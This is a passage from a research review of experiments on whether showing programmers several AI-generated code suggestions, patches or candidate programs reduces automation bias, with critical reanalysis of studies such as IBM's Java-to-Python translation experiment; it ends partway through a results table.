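# Does showing several code suggestions instead of one reduce automation bias? The experimental evidence

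## Automation bias in programming and the case for showing alternatives

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of checking it oneself. Much of the older research on it concerns aviation and the monitoring of automated systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international panel of experts, lists two kinds of failure from those settings: overlooking a problem because the system did not flag it, and acting on wrong advice from the system. Programmers now face the second kind. Coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot use a large language model to write a function, or a whole change to a project, on request. The code usually looks competent, and the programmer has to decide whether to keep it.

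The same model can produce many different answers to one request, so one possible simple remedy is to show the programmer several of them. A programmer who sees only one function may never think about how it treats an empty list, but seeing two that treat it differently gives them a reason to ask which is right. Experiments are needed to test whether people really behave this way, and their results are easy to misread without a clear definition of success.

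### Two ways to be wrong about a suggestion

In this report, a candidate is any output that a system offers for a given request, and an alternative is any candidate after the first. A suggestion can be right or wrong, and a programmer can accept or reject it, which gives four outcomes. *Who's the Leader?* (2025), a study of novices debugging machine-learning code with ChatGPT, sorts these into two kinds of correct reliance and two kinds of mistake. Overreliance is accepting a wrong suggestion, and is measured by P(accept | wrong), the share of wrong suggestions that people accept. Underreliance is rejecting a right suggestion, and is measured by P(reject | right), the share of right suggestions that people reject. Reliance is appropriate when both rates are low.

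A fall in overreliance, the share of wrong suggestions that programmers accept, means little unless we also know how many right suggestions they accept. Suppose an assistant makes 100 suggestions, 80 right and 20 wrong, and a programmer accepts 72 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. The tool then starts to show alternatives, and overreliance drops from 50% to 25%. Two different changes in behaviour could produce that drop.

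| | Wrong accepted (of 20) | Right rejected (of 80) | Correct decisions (of 100) | Wrong share of accepted code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 (50%) | 8 (10%) | 82 | 12% |
| After, if doubt falls on everything | 5 (25%) | 44 (55%) | 51 | 12% |
| After, if doubt falls on wrong suggestions | 5 (25%) | 8 (10%) | 87 | 6% |

In the middle row, the programmer rejects half of the suggestions she used to accept, good and bad alike. This halves her overreliance, and rejecting every suggestion would reduce it to zero. A paper that reported only that rate could claim success, but the code she still accepts contains the same proportion of mistakes as before, and she has lost 36 good suggestions.

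Measuring only total reliance can also hide overreliance. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 novices debugged machine-learning code with two chatbots, one that tended to agree with them and one that did so much less. They relied on the two at about the same rate (p = .83), but far more of their reliance on the agreeable chatbot was overreliance. *Who's the Leader?* found more underreliance when participants directed the debugging themselves and more overreliance when they followed the model, so a design that moves people from following to directing may reduce overreliance but increase underreliance.

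### How much faulty code gets through

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) is one of the few studies of programmers that report both rates. In it, 86 Python programmers each judged ten short functions, each paired with an assertion written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code stating what must be true of, in this case, the function's output. The design balanced correct and incorrect assertions. Participants accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions and caught 49.0% of the incorrect ones, so P(accept | wrong) was 51% and P(reject | right) was 26%. For a function that returns the common elements of two lists, 92% recognised the correct assertion and 10% caught the incorrect one.

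Participants rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. Those who caught an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, and those who missed it took 97 seconds.

These are the best baseline figures available, but an assertion is one line, and a programmer may judge a forty-line completion differently. The experiment also had no condition with human-written assertions, so it cannot distinguish deference to a machine from the difficulty of spotting a logical error. Kaufman and Murali offer both explanations.

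Planting a known error measures deference more directly. In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) assigned 76 freelance developers to four conditions and gave them a password-storage task. A doctored ChatGPT-like assistant recommended MD5, a hash function long known to be unsafe for storing passwords. Of the participants warned that the recommendation was insecure, 32% still accepted weak code, often with confidence in their choice. Because the study planted a bad recommendation and included no good one for comparison, it measures overreliance but not underreliance.

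Most of the security literature grades finished programs instead of individual decisions. Its starting point is a 2023 experiment in which Perry and colleagues gave security tasks to 47 students and professionals. Those with an assistant built on an early OpenAI code model wrote less secure programs and were more likely to think them secure. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) found no such harm with Google's Gemini. They assigned 159 developers to no AI, the free version or the paid version, and scored working programs on five security points. The averages were 1.81, 2.07 and 2.26, but the differences were not statistically significant. If anything, Gemini helped a little, since 40% of the programs written without it stored passwords insecurely, compared with 19% of those written with it.

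*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for 44 professional developers, who each did one Java task with Copilot and another without. On the harder task, obtaining permission to read a user's Gmail account, 10 of 22 developers produced working code without Copilot and 20 of 22 with it. No program in either condition was fully secure. Only two of the Copilot users and five of the developers working without it said their solution to that task was insecure.

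So programmers ship flawed AI code, often without knowing it, but they do much the same with code they write themselves. A study of finished programs cannot measure the rate of overreliance, because it does not separate automation bias from ordinary ignorance of security. Newer models do not settle the matter either. A better model makes fewer wrong suggestions, but programmers may still accept the same share of them.

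Self-reports are more alarming but less informative. In the survey *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), only 25.0% of respondents said they read every line of AI-generated code before running it, and 99.1% had at some point accepted code that later revealed a subtle bug. The second figure includes anyone who had done so even once. There is also some evidence that programmers keep checking code when they know a machine wrote it. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 participants as they reviewed code with or without a label attributing it to a language model. Participants spent more time on the labelled code and scrutinized it no less. However, programmers are more watchful when reviewing code in a laboratory than when accepting a completion in the middle of their own work.

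### Trust and reliance

Asking people whether alternatives made them more sceptical doesn't show whether they rely on the suggestions less. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, adopt a distinction from older human factors research between trust, which is an attitude, and reliance, which is a behaviour. Programmers can distrust an assistant and still rely on it. Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, studied 21 students and 80 freelancers on a password-storage task. Participants voiced doubts about the security advice of AI assistants, mentioning outdated information and possible vulnerabilities, but still frequently pasted in the generated code.

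The clearest measurement of the gap comes from outside programming. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) asked researchers at NASA to edit AI-written drafts about four papers on Mars exploration. Each of the 26 participants did one task with an ordinary interface that linked answers to source passages, and another with PaperTrail. PaperTrail splits an answer into separate claims, matches each to evidence in the papers, and marks the claims that have no support. Trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 4.22 with the ordinary interface to 3.68 with PaperTrail (d = 0.44, p = .015).

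Reliance did not follow. Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured it by how much of the draft survived:

$$\text{Reliance} = 1 - \frac{\text{edit distance between draft and final text}}{\text{length of the longer text}}$$

Both quantities are word counts, so an untouched draft scores 1. The averages were 0.73 with the ordinary interface and 0.75 with PaperTrail (p = .313). People were warier of the model with PaperTrail but used about as much of its text.

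The result is a good warning against treating lower trust as a sign of better checking, but it has limits. With 26 people, the study could easily have missed a modest change in behaviour. The analysis also excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, some because they rushed through without touching the interface, and those people may well have been the most reliant. Most importantly, the score measures how much text survives, which is different from overreliance. Polishing a true sentence lowers the score as much as deleting a false one, and a participant who checks every claim and finds nothing wrong gets the maximum score of 1.

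### Where several candidates come from

A language model writes code one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Sampling means drawing the next token at random according to those probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating. Running this procedure five times produces five candidates, which can diverge early because each token affects the probabilities of all that follow.

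A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draws are. If $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ at the standard temperature of 1, then at temperature $T$ it becomes

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A model choosing a function to scramble a password might give SHA-256 a probability of 60%, PBKDF2 30% and scrypt 10%. SHA-256 is common but too fast to protect passwords well, and the other two are safer. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become 78%, 20% and 2%, so most candidates will use SHA-256. At a temperature of 2, they become 47%, 33% and 19%. A high temperature also makes unlikely tokens more probable everywhere else in the code, which produces more nonsense.

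Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial completions. At each step, it extends each one with every promising next token and keeps the results with the highest total probability, without any random sampling, until the completions are finished. The final completions are all likely and often nearly identical.

Neither method guarantees candidates that differ in a useful way. Two functions may differ only in their variable names. Inconsistency, meaning disagreement in substance, could alert a programmer, but a tool meant to show it has to search for it.

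Generating several suggestions makes it more likely that at least one is correct. Becker, Luxton-Reilly and colleagues (2022) note in *Programming Is Hard* that Codex, the OpenAI model behind the first Copilot, solved 29% of a set of test problems with a single attempt and 70% with repeated sampling. The larger figure counts a problem as solved if any of the samples passes the tests. A programmer without such tests has to read the samples to find a correct one.

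Whole-completion alternatives are several complete versions of the requested code, and tools present them in different ways. Some list them in a panel. Others show one at a time in the editor and let the programmer cycle through the rest with a key, so the programmer has to compare the code on the screen with code they remember. A tool can also show two versions side by side and mark the differences, or have several agents work on the same request, each returning a whole solution that may span many files.

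Local alternatives are options for a single point inside one completion, such as another function call. *HILDE* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025) presents an assistant that offers them. It highlights a few tokens where the choice matters, and programmers can open one to see the model's other candidate tokens, each with a short explanation. The paper argues that when programmers are shown alternative whole completions, they have to work out the meaningful differences themselves.

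### What alternatives might do

Anaya González and colleagues argue for showing programmers alternatives. In their view, programmers who see only one answer do not learn about other strategies, trust the answer because they have nothing to compare it with, and have little control over the result beyond rewording the request.

The most promising mechanism is disagreement between candidates. If candidates conflict more often when the first one is wrong than when it is right, developers can treat a conflict as a warning, and P(accept | wrong) should fall while P(reject | right) stays about the same. Kaufman and Murali's follow-up, in which ten developers thought aloud, gives this some indirect support. Developers did well on assertions they could check clause by clause against the code, but when they fell back on intuition they were wrong in 7 of 12 cases. A second candidate gives them something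 else to compare, although it is harder to learn from comparing two programs than from comparing a program with its specification, because both programs may be wrong.

Showing alternatives may also work just by slowing people down. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reviews experiments with other decision aids, which found that making users engage with a task before they see the AI's answer reduces overreliance but requires more effort. But extra time alone is a weak remedy. When Kaufman and Murali added an accurate comment to an assertion, participants spent about 20 seconds longer on the assertion and judged it no more accurately. A delay that makes people generally hesitant would produce the result in the middle row of the table.

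A third possible benefit is that a list can introduce programmers to better options, even if it doesn't make them more sceptical. A programmer who has never heard of scrypt may see it in a list, read that it is safer, and pick it. This improves her code even if she hasn't checked any of the suggestions.

The first objection is that alternatives give the programmer more to check. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) summarises research by Vasconcelos and colleagues, according to which people check an AI's answer when the effort is small relative to what they gain. A marked difference between alternatives can make checking easier by showing the programmer where to look, but five functions also take more effort to read than one. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants were less likely to correct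 an AI's faulty annotations when correcting them took extra effort. A programmer facing a long list may likewise take the first item and move on. That item would then work as a default, just as a single suggestion would, and the two rates would hardly change.

The most worrying possibility is that alternatives make automation bias worse. If four out of five candidates hash the password with SHA-256, that starts to look like the standard method. Candidates from the same model often share an error, but the programmer treats their agreement as independent confirmation. P(accept | wrong) would then rise specifically on requests where the model is consistently wrong.

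These predictions could all be true. Disagreement could help on requests where the model's suggestions vary, and agreement could mislead on requests where the model is consistently wrong, so an average over both kinds of request might show no effect.

### What a direct test needs

An experiment testing whether alternatives reduce automation bias needs to randomly assign whether programmers see one suggestion or several. Observing who asks for alternatives in an ordinary editor is not enough, because programmers who ask have often already begun to doubt the first suggestion. The first suggestion should be identical in both conditions, so that only the presence of the others differs.

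The experimenters must also know which suggestions are right, and include enough right and wrong ones. Some sets should have a wrong first candidate and a right one further down, some should have only right candidates, and some should have only wrong ones, preferably wrong in the same way. Only the last kind can show whether repetition misleads participants. Participants must be able to reject every candidate, since otherwise a forced choice will look like acceptance.

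Finally, the study has to report both rates. Grading the finished program can't replace them, because several candidates are more likely than one to include a correct answer, so the final code can improve without programmers becoming more vigilant. Trust ratings can't replace them either, as PaperTrail showed.

The baseline studies fall short of this in different ways. Kaufman and Murali knew which assertions were wrong and measured both rates, but showed only one assertion at a time. Mousavi et al. and Jost et al. randomised access to an assistant, not the number of candidates. An earlier experiment varied that number, giving 32 engineers either one machine translation of a program or five.

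## One machine translation or five: an experiment with 32 engineers

In the earlier experiment, *Better Together?* (2022), Weisz, Muller and colleagues at IBM asked 32 of the company's engineers to translate code from Java into Python, once alone and once with help from a machine translator. Their main question was whether flawed AI code is useful, but they also randomised how many versions of the code the engineers received. When designing the study, they thought engineers might easily find errors by looking for differences between the versions.

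### Design and scoring

Each participant had two 30-minute tasks. One was to translate a trie, a tree that stores words letter by letter, and the other a priority queue, a collection that always returns its most urgent item first. The Java originals had 93 and 83 lines of code. For one task, participants also received AI translations, with a warning that these might contain errors. They could search the web and run their code. The researchers deliberately set more work than anyone could finish, because they could not have measured whether the AI helped if everyone had completed the tasks.

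The experiment has a mixed factorial design, which means that it tested every combination of several factors, comparing some within each person and others between people. Every engineer worked both with and without AI, while the number of translations (one or five) and their quality (worse or better) differed between engineers. Sixteen people got one translation and 16 got five, and half of each group got the better quality, so each of the four combinations had eight people. The researchers also balanced the order of the tasks, which mattered because participants made noticeably fewer errors on their second task than on their first.

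The translations came from TransCoder, a model that could handle single methods but not whole classes, so the researchers translated each class method by method and tidied up the result. They produced the better translations with the model's ordinary beam search and the worse ones by making the search skip the most likely tokens. Even the better translations were poor. Between 11% and 67% of the methods in a translation worked, and some of the code was nonsense. One version of the trie, for example, searched folders on the computer's disk.

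To score a program, the researchers corrected it with as few changes as they could until it passed their tests, and then counted and classified the places they had changed. The main measure is the number of errors per line:

$$\text{Error rate} = \frac{\text{mistranslations} + \text{leftover Java} + \text{irrelevant code} + \text{missing code} + \text{missing documentation}}{\text{lines of code}}$$

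A 60-line program with 18 errors scores .30. Because a missing comment counts as much as a bug that breaks the program, the researchers also measured the share of methods that passed the tests without correction.

### Same code, more strain

| | No AI | One translation | Five translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per line | .63 | .32 | about .30 |
| Methods correct | 31.4% | 50.2% | 51.6% |
| Mental demand (of 20) | 12.6 | 10.4 | 14.1 |
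| Frustration (of 20) | 8.6 | 4.9 | 9.1 |

AI translations halved the error rate, but having five translations instead of one made no detectable difference (F(1,25) = .006). The F statistic compares the variation between groups with the variation within them and tends to be around 1 by chance alone, so .006 means the two groups did almost equally well. The share of correct methods hardly differed either. Translation quality did matter. Engineers with the better translations finished with .22 errors per line, compared with .40 for those with the worse ones (F(1,25) = 15.8, p = .001).

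The results table in the manuscript by Weisz and colleagues misprints the error rate with five translations as .50, which makes five look much worse than one to anyone who reads only the table. The correct figure must be about .30, because the two groups were the same size, the group with one translation averaged .32, and the average over everyone who worked with AI was .31. A gap between .32 and .50 would also be as large as the gap between worse and better translations, which produced an F of 15.8.

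The rows on mental demand and frustration come from NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire. Engineers with five translations reported more of both than engineers with one (p = .02 and p < .01). Compared with working without AI, the task was less frustrating on average with one translation, but not with five. Of the 16 engineers who received five translations, 9 said that was too many, while only 3 of the 16 who received one wanted more.

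### How engineers used the extra versions

The participants thought aloud as they worked, and Weisz and colleagues describe two main styles. Some engineers adopted one whole translation and repaired it. Others built their program from pieces of several.

One engineer of the first kind read all five translations, copied one into the empty file and checked it line by line against the Java. This engineer found errors through that check and used the other translations mostly for repairs, sometimes finding a fix there when none was obvious. An engineer of the second kind went through the program method by method, looked over the five versions of each, quickly chose one and tested it. The alternatives prompted this engineer to compare versions, but only hastily, and he or she relied mostly on tests to check the code.

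Neither style quite fits the case for alternatives, which predicts that a programmer will see two versions disagree and ask which is right. Such a comparison could often have caught the errors. One participant, who had a single translation, noticed that the model had turned "size - 1" into "size" and remarked that someone skimming the code could easily miss it. A second version with the correct expression would have exposed the mistake, but only to someone who had both files open at that line.

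The engineers had no help comparing the five translations, which were in separate files in the editor. One participant complained of losing track of files as their tabs slid out of view. Another saw little use in five versions and suggested a tool that would show the differences between them. Weisz and colleagues conclude that working with several similar-looking programs may have taken too much effort. Their result therefore applies to translations shown without their differences marked, and an interface that highlights those differences could do better.

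In another remark, an engineer with five translations reported consulting the AI's code far more than the Java original. This is a risk because the Java was the only reliable standard of correctness on the screen, and comparing the five versions with each other cannot reveal a mistake that they all share. But the remark is only one person's account, and an engineer with a single translation could do the same.

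### How large an effect could the study have missed?

A null result from 16 people per group is weak evidence that there is no effect. With two groups of size $n$, the usual 5% threshold for significance and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the difference has to be about

$$d = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} = 2.8\sqrt{\frac{2}{16}} \approx 1$$

standard deviation. By the usual conventions 0.8 is already a large effect and 0.5 a moderate one. An experiment of this size would detect a moderate effect less than a third of the time.

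The published statistics also allow a rough estimate of the effect in errors per line. Once the analysis accounts for the quality of the translations, the data structure and the order of the tasks, the remaining standard deviation between engineers is about .13. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of showing five translations instead of one then runs from roughly .09 fewer errors per line to .09 more. This excludes a benefit as large as halving the error rate from .32 to .16, but not a fall to .24, which would be a worthwhile reduction of a quarter.

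The significant results of other tests are little evidence that the sample was large enough to detect a difference between one translation and five. Weisz and colleagues believe it was large enough, because many of their tests found significant effects of medium or large size. But the comparison of working with and without AI was more sensitive, since it measured each engineer twice, and it concerned a very large effect. A study can have ample power to detect that AI halves the error rate and still be too small to detect that four more translations reduce it by a tenth.

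The findings on workload deserve some caution for the same reason. The differences in frustration and mental demand are each about one standard deviation, which is near the smallest difference that a study of this size can reliably detect. Small studies tend to overestimate the effects that reach significance, and the questionnaire covered several other aspects of workload. Five translations are very plausibly more tiring than one, and the participants' comments support this, but the true difference may well be smaller than four points out of 20.

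### The single translation was the best or the worst of the five

The experiment has another problem, which the paper does not discuss. The researchers scored 20 AI translations, in four sets of five, so the engineers who got a single translation must have received one from these sets. We can tell which one from the error rates.

| | Error rate of the single translation | Error rates of the five |
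|---|---|---|
| Trie, worse quality | .60 | .37 to .60 |
| Priority queue, worse quality | .48 | .38 to .48 |
| Trie, better quality | .29 | .29 to .34 |
| Priority queue, better quality | .16 | .16 to .32 |

In the worse-quality condition, the single translation had the highest error rate in its set, so the other four were at least as good and engineers could gain from seeing them. In the better-quality condition, it had the lowest error rate, so the other four were no better and only added distraction. Five translations might have helped the first group and harmed the second, and the two effects would cancel out in the average. The statistical model included a term for this interaction between number and quality, but the paper reports no result for it. With eight people in each combination, the interaction would have been hard to detect.

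Averaged over the four sets, the single translations had .38 errors per line, and the engineers who received them finished with .32. The best translation in each set of five averaged .30. Engineers with five translations also finished with about .30, so on average they did no better than someone who picked the best of the five and handed it in unchanged. They may have chosen well and repaired little, or chosen at random and repaired more, since either could produce the same error rate.

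Weisz and colleagues tried to separate the engineers' own contribution from the quality of the translations they received, but their method treats the two groups differently. They counted an engineer as improving the code only if the final program had a lower error rate than the best translation in that engineer's set. Suppose two engineers translate the trie with worse-quality help and both finish with an error rate of .45. The engineer who received one translation, at .60, has improved it by .15, but the engineer who received five, ranging from .37 to .60, has made no improvement, even after starting from the .60 version and doing the same work. Similarly, an engineer with five translations counts as making the code worse only by finishing above the worst of them. This makes it unfair to compare improvement between the groups, so the paper's finding that the number of translations did not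 predict improvement is weak evidence.

By this measure, 17 of the 32 engineers (53%) improved on the AI's code, 6 finished within the range of their translations, and 9 made it worse. The paper's conclusion gives 59%, which appears to be an error, since the three counts add up to 32. Recent practice was the only significant predictor of success. Engineers who had written Python in the past month had about 15 times the odds of improving the code, compared with those who had last written it earlier in the year.

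### Errors in the final program are not acceptances

Even a much larger version of this experiment would not show whether several suggestions reduce automation bias, because it did not measure whether engineers accepted wrong code. A faulty method raises the error rate equally whether the engineer read it and judged it correct (overreliance), knew it was broken but ran out of time, or introduced the fault while editing. The second case was likely, because nobody could finish the task.

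Underreliance is even harder to detect from the scores. An engineer who distrusts a correct method and replaces it with another correct one gets the same score as an engineer who kept it, only later. If seeing five translations made the engineers more suspicious of everything, they would have caught more bugs, but also wasted more time on good code and had less time left for repairs. The final error rate could then stay the same even though their behaviour had changed a great deal. The higher mental demand is consistent with this explanation, but equally consistent with engineers spending their effort on finding the right tab.

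Kaufman, Murali and colleagues used a better measure in their experiment on assertions, which produced 860 separate decisions that they could score as right or wrong. Weisz and colleagues had only one final program per engineer in each condition. They already knew which methods in each translation failed the tests, so they could have asked engineers to mark each method as acceptable or not before editing it. The share of faulty methods that engineers marked as acceptable with five translations on the screen would have directly measured overreliance.

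### A translator that few people trusted blindly

TransCoder is also a poor stand-in for a current coding assistant. On average, fewer than half of the methods in the study's translations worked. *Cross-Model Cross-Language AI Coding Agent Performance* (2026) tested three coding agents on parallel versions of twelve classical algorithms in Julia, Python and C++, a more demanding task than translating a trie. It found the agents highly effective at producing correct code with minimal help from the user.

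Automation bias requires people to be inclined to believe the machine, and the IBM engineers had little reason to believe this one. The instructions told them to expect errors, and 30 of the 32 said afterwards that they had noticed at least a few. One engineer compared the work to fixing buggy old code. A second candidate can do little to raise doubts in someone who already has them. A programmer whose assistant is nearly always right has more to gain from a sign that a particular answer is doubtful.

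But better models also make alternatives less rewarding to read. If 19 suggestions in 20 are correct, most comparisons between candidates will turn up only differences of style, and programmers may soon stop comparing them. The finding that seems most likely to hold for newer models is that comparing candidates is tiring, since today's assistants write programs much longer than the 60 or so lines these engineers compared.

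### Later experiments

No later experiment appears to have randomised how many complete versions of a program people see. Researchers have studied how programmers choose among automatically generated bug fixes, a related task, but most research on multiple suggestions covers only the code. Gəruslu, Aliyeva and Tüzün (2026), in *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code*, reviewed 24 empirical studies. Only one dealt with inspecting several suggestions instead of one, and it analysed GitHub Copilot's output without human participants. Its results can show how far down a list a correct answer may lie, but not whether programmers would recognise it.

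The most similar later study used ordinary questions instead of code. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed 19 people, nearly all of them graduate students, one GPT-4 answer and ten GPT-4 answers to the same question, and found no significant differences in workload or trust. With so few participants, this null result is even less conclusive than IBM's. Some participants commented that ten similar answers made them more confident that the model was right.

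## Choosing among generated patches and synthesized programs

Programmers were choosing among machine-generated candidates well before language models could write useful code. Automated program repair tools take a program that fails at least one test and search for a patch, a small change to the code, that makes every test pass. Because most test suites are incomplete, many patches can pass them, including some that only hide the bug. A repair tool may therefore return dozens of patches and leave the programmer to find a correct one, if there is one.

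Most of the tools in these experiments are obsolete, but programmers still face the same problem. Even after a coding agent has run the tests, the programmer has to judge whether code that passes them is correct.

### Five patches or none

In *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches* (2019), Cambronero, Shen and colleagues asked 12 developers from MIT's doctoral programme in computer science to fix two bugs in C code. One was in a library for TIFF images and the other in PHP's function for comparing strings. Six developers received five patches for each bug, only one of which was correct, and the other six received none. All five patches passed the tests and changed the same line. The researchers told the group without patches which line that was, so both groups knew where the bug was. Eight of the developers had 40 minutes per bug, and four had 20 to 25.

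Cambronero and colleagues report that developers given patches submitted roughly as many correct fixes as those without, with negligible differences in time. Of the 12 submissions from developers with patches, seven were supplied patches left unchanged, one was a supplied patch with a small edit, and four were the developers' own work. Most of the supplied patches they chose were wrong. A random choice among the five patches would be wrong four times out of five, so the developers may have done little better than chance.

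Screen recordings suggest why. Developers spent only 21% of their time reading the patches and most of the rest trying to understand the program. To compare patches, they put files side by side or flipped between them, often to find a difference of a single condition. They largely ignored patches that made drastic changes. They spent about 3% of the available time on the two patches that disabled a whole branch of the code, one of which was the correct fix for the PHP bug. In five of the 12 submissions, the developer chose a patch that passed the tests and tried no other, despite having been told repeatedly in the instructions that passing the tests did not make a patch correct.

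This experiment compares five patches with none rather than with one, so it cannot show whether the other four made anyone more or less critical of the first. Its groups of six can also reliably detect only differences of about 1.6 standard deviations, by the formula used above for the IBM experiment. The recordings are more informative than the null result because they show that developers who have several candidates may hardly compare them.

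### When a wrong patch passes the tests

Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun (2024), in *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?*, studied the effect of showing people a single patch. Each of the 40 participants, all computer science students, had about 30 minutes for each of four bugs, drawn from nine real defects in open-source Java projects. They got no suggestion for one bug and one patch for each of the other three: a correct patch by the project's developers, a correct patch from a repair tool, and a wrong patch from a repair tool. Every patch passed the project's tests. Participants did not know where a patch came from or whether it was correct, but the researchers told them that passing the tests did not prove a bug was fixed.

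| Suggestion | Correct fix | Passed tests but wrong | Failed tests | No fix submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 6 | 4 | 15 |
| Wrong patch | 8 | 27 | 2 | 3 |
| Correct patch from a tool | 44 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct patch from developers | 39 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The last two rows add up to more than 80 because the tool and the developers produced the same patch for one defect, so both rows include that defect's nine sessions.

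With a wrong patch, 27 of 40 participants (68%) submitted a fix that passed the tests but was wrong, compared with 6 of 40 without a suggestion. The number who submitted nothing fell from 15 to 3, which corresponds to more than half of that increase. So the wrong patch mostly led people to submit a bad fix where they would otherwise have submitted none, rather than replacing good fixes with bad ones. A team may well prefer no fix to a bad one, because it then knows the bug is still open.

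The abstract's figures, a 14,000% increase in success with a correct patch and a 65% decrease with a wrong one, are changes in odds estimated by a statistical model. Without a suggestion, 38% of participants fixed the bug, compared with 98% who had a tool's correct patch and 20% who had a wrong one. The fall from 38% to 20% was not quite significant (p = .08), but the rise in wrong fixes that passed the tests clearly was.

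These results approximate the rates of overreliance and underreliance. People given a wrong patch usually submitted a wrong fix, while people given a correct patch failed to submit a correct fix in only 6 of 89 cases (7%). Overreliance was therefore high and underreliance low, which left many errors that showing alternatives might have prevented. The rates are not exact because some participants wrote their own faulty fixes instead of accepting the supplied patch.

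Participants had some doubts about the wrong patches. They rated them 6.1 out of 10 for quality on average, compared with 8.8 for the tools' correct patches, and one wrote that the patch had removed the error but that they suspected it was incorrect. As with PaperTrail, people used the machine's output despite their doubts. Eladawy and colleagues found no evidence that more experienced programmers were better at resisting wrong patches.

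*Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids* (Tao, Kim and colleagues, 2014) found a similar pattern in an earlier experiment with 95 students, software engineers and crowdworkers. Of the fixes they submitted, 48% were correct when they knew only which method contained the bug, 71% when they also had a high-quality patch, and 33% when they also had a low-quality one. Quality meant how acceptable other programmers had found the patch, which is a looser measure than correctness.

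### Browsing programs and answering questions

Programming by example handles several candidates differently. The user gives the system a few examples of the desired result, and the system searches for a program that reproduces them. Excel's Flash Fill, for instance, can learn to extract surnames from a column of full names after the user types one or two. But many programs can fit the same examples. "Take the second word" and "take the last word" both turn "Ada Lovelace" into "Lovelace", but for "John von Neumann" the first returns "von" and the second returns "Neumann".

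There can be as many as 10<sup>30</sup> such programs, but the system can store them because they share parts. For example, 1,000 rules for locating the start of a piece of text and 1,000 for locating its end would combine into a million programs, but the system would store only the 2,000 rules.

Mayer, Soares and colleagues (2015), in *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example*, added two aids to a programming-by-example system. The first lets users browse alternative programs. It describes the highest-ranked program in English, and users can click on a part, such as the rule for where a name ends, to see up to five alternatives for that part.

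The second aid asks the user questions. The system makes variants of the highest-ranked program by swapping in alternative parts, runs them on the user's file, and asks which result is right at the first place where the results differ. When extracting author names from a paper, for example, the user might have to choose between "D. Richards" and "C. D. Richards", or reject both. The system adds the answer as a new example and searches again for programs that fit all the examples.

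In the experiment, 29 people with anything from no programming experience to nearly 20 years of it extracted data from three text files. Each person used the basic interface for one file, the browsing aid for another and the questions for the third. The basic interface showed the results of the highest-ranked program, and users could correct them by adding examples. This experiment therefore comes closer to comparing one candidate with several than the experiment by Cambronero and colleagues does. The researchers chose 31 points in the files in advance as needing attention and counted the errors at those points.

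People made fewer errors with the questions than with the basic interface (p = .01). They also made fewer with the browsing aid (p = .06). Mayer and colleagues describe both reductions as significant, but the second just misses the usual threshold. The two aids did not differ detectably, and neither changed the time people took.

The usage figures matter more here than the p-values. Of the 29 participants, 27 used the questions when they were available, but only 13 opened the panel that described the program, and only 4 of those reported using the list of alternatives. At most a handful of people can have benefited from seeing alternative programs, so something else probably explains most of any reduction in errors. Mayer and colleagues suggest that people with the extra panel may have looked at the screen for longer and caught more mistakes, but the completion times do not clearly support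 this.

The people who finished the study may also have been unusually patient with the tool, since more than 50 others dropped out before finishing the last task. The error counts do include the tasks that the dropouts completed.

### Why a question is easier than a list

Suppose an assistant writes two functions that average a list of numbers. One returns 0 for an empty list and the other raises an error. A programmer who receives both has to work out what each does, discover that they differ on empty lists, and decide which behaviour is right. A tool that runs both functions can do the first two steps, then prompt the programmer to choose what should happen with an empty list. The programmer only has to make that decision, which requires knowing what the code is for.

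A question also gives the programmer reason to doubt particular candidates. If the programmer answers that an empty list should raise an error, the tool can discard every candidate that returns 0. This should reduce overreliance without making the programmer reject good code, which is the result in the last row of the first section's table. A list of five functions doesn't show which ones to doubt, so the programmer may distrust all five or none.

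Asking the user questions also works with far more candidates than anyone could read. If each question halved the set, narrowing 10<sup>30</sup> programs to one would take about 100 questions. In the study by Mayer and colleagues, no field needed more than five, since the tool does not need to distinguish between programs that produce the same results on the user's file. But if every candidate returns 0 for an empty list, the tool has no reason to ask what an empty list should return.

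### Questions about patches

*Interactive Patch Filtering as Debugging Aid* (Liang, Ji and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to program repair, in an experiment that separates reading candidates from answering questions about them. Its tool, InPaFer, turns differences between the patches into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain method needs changing, whether a certain line should run during the failing test, or whether a variable should have a certain value. Each answer removes the patches that contradict it.

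One bug in the experiment was in code that calculates a weighted variance. The correct patch changed which weights the program added up. Two of the wrong patches made the program take a shortcut that set the variance to zero, which happened to pass the test. A programmer who says that the line with the shortcut should not run eliminates both patches at once.

Thirty students each worked on four Java bugs. For each bug, ten students had no patches, ten had a plain list of patches and ten had InPaFer. For two of the bugs, every patch was wrong, and the students did not know this.

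| Bug | Patches (correct ones) | Fixed with no patches | Fixed with a plain list | Fixed with InPaFer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart 9 | 26 (4) | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Math 41 | 48 (1) | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Lang 14 | 8 (0) | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
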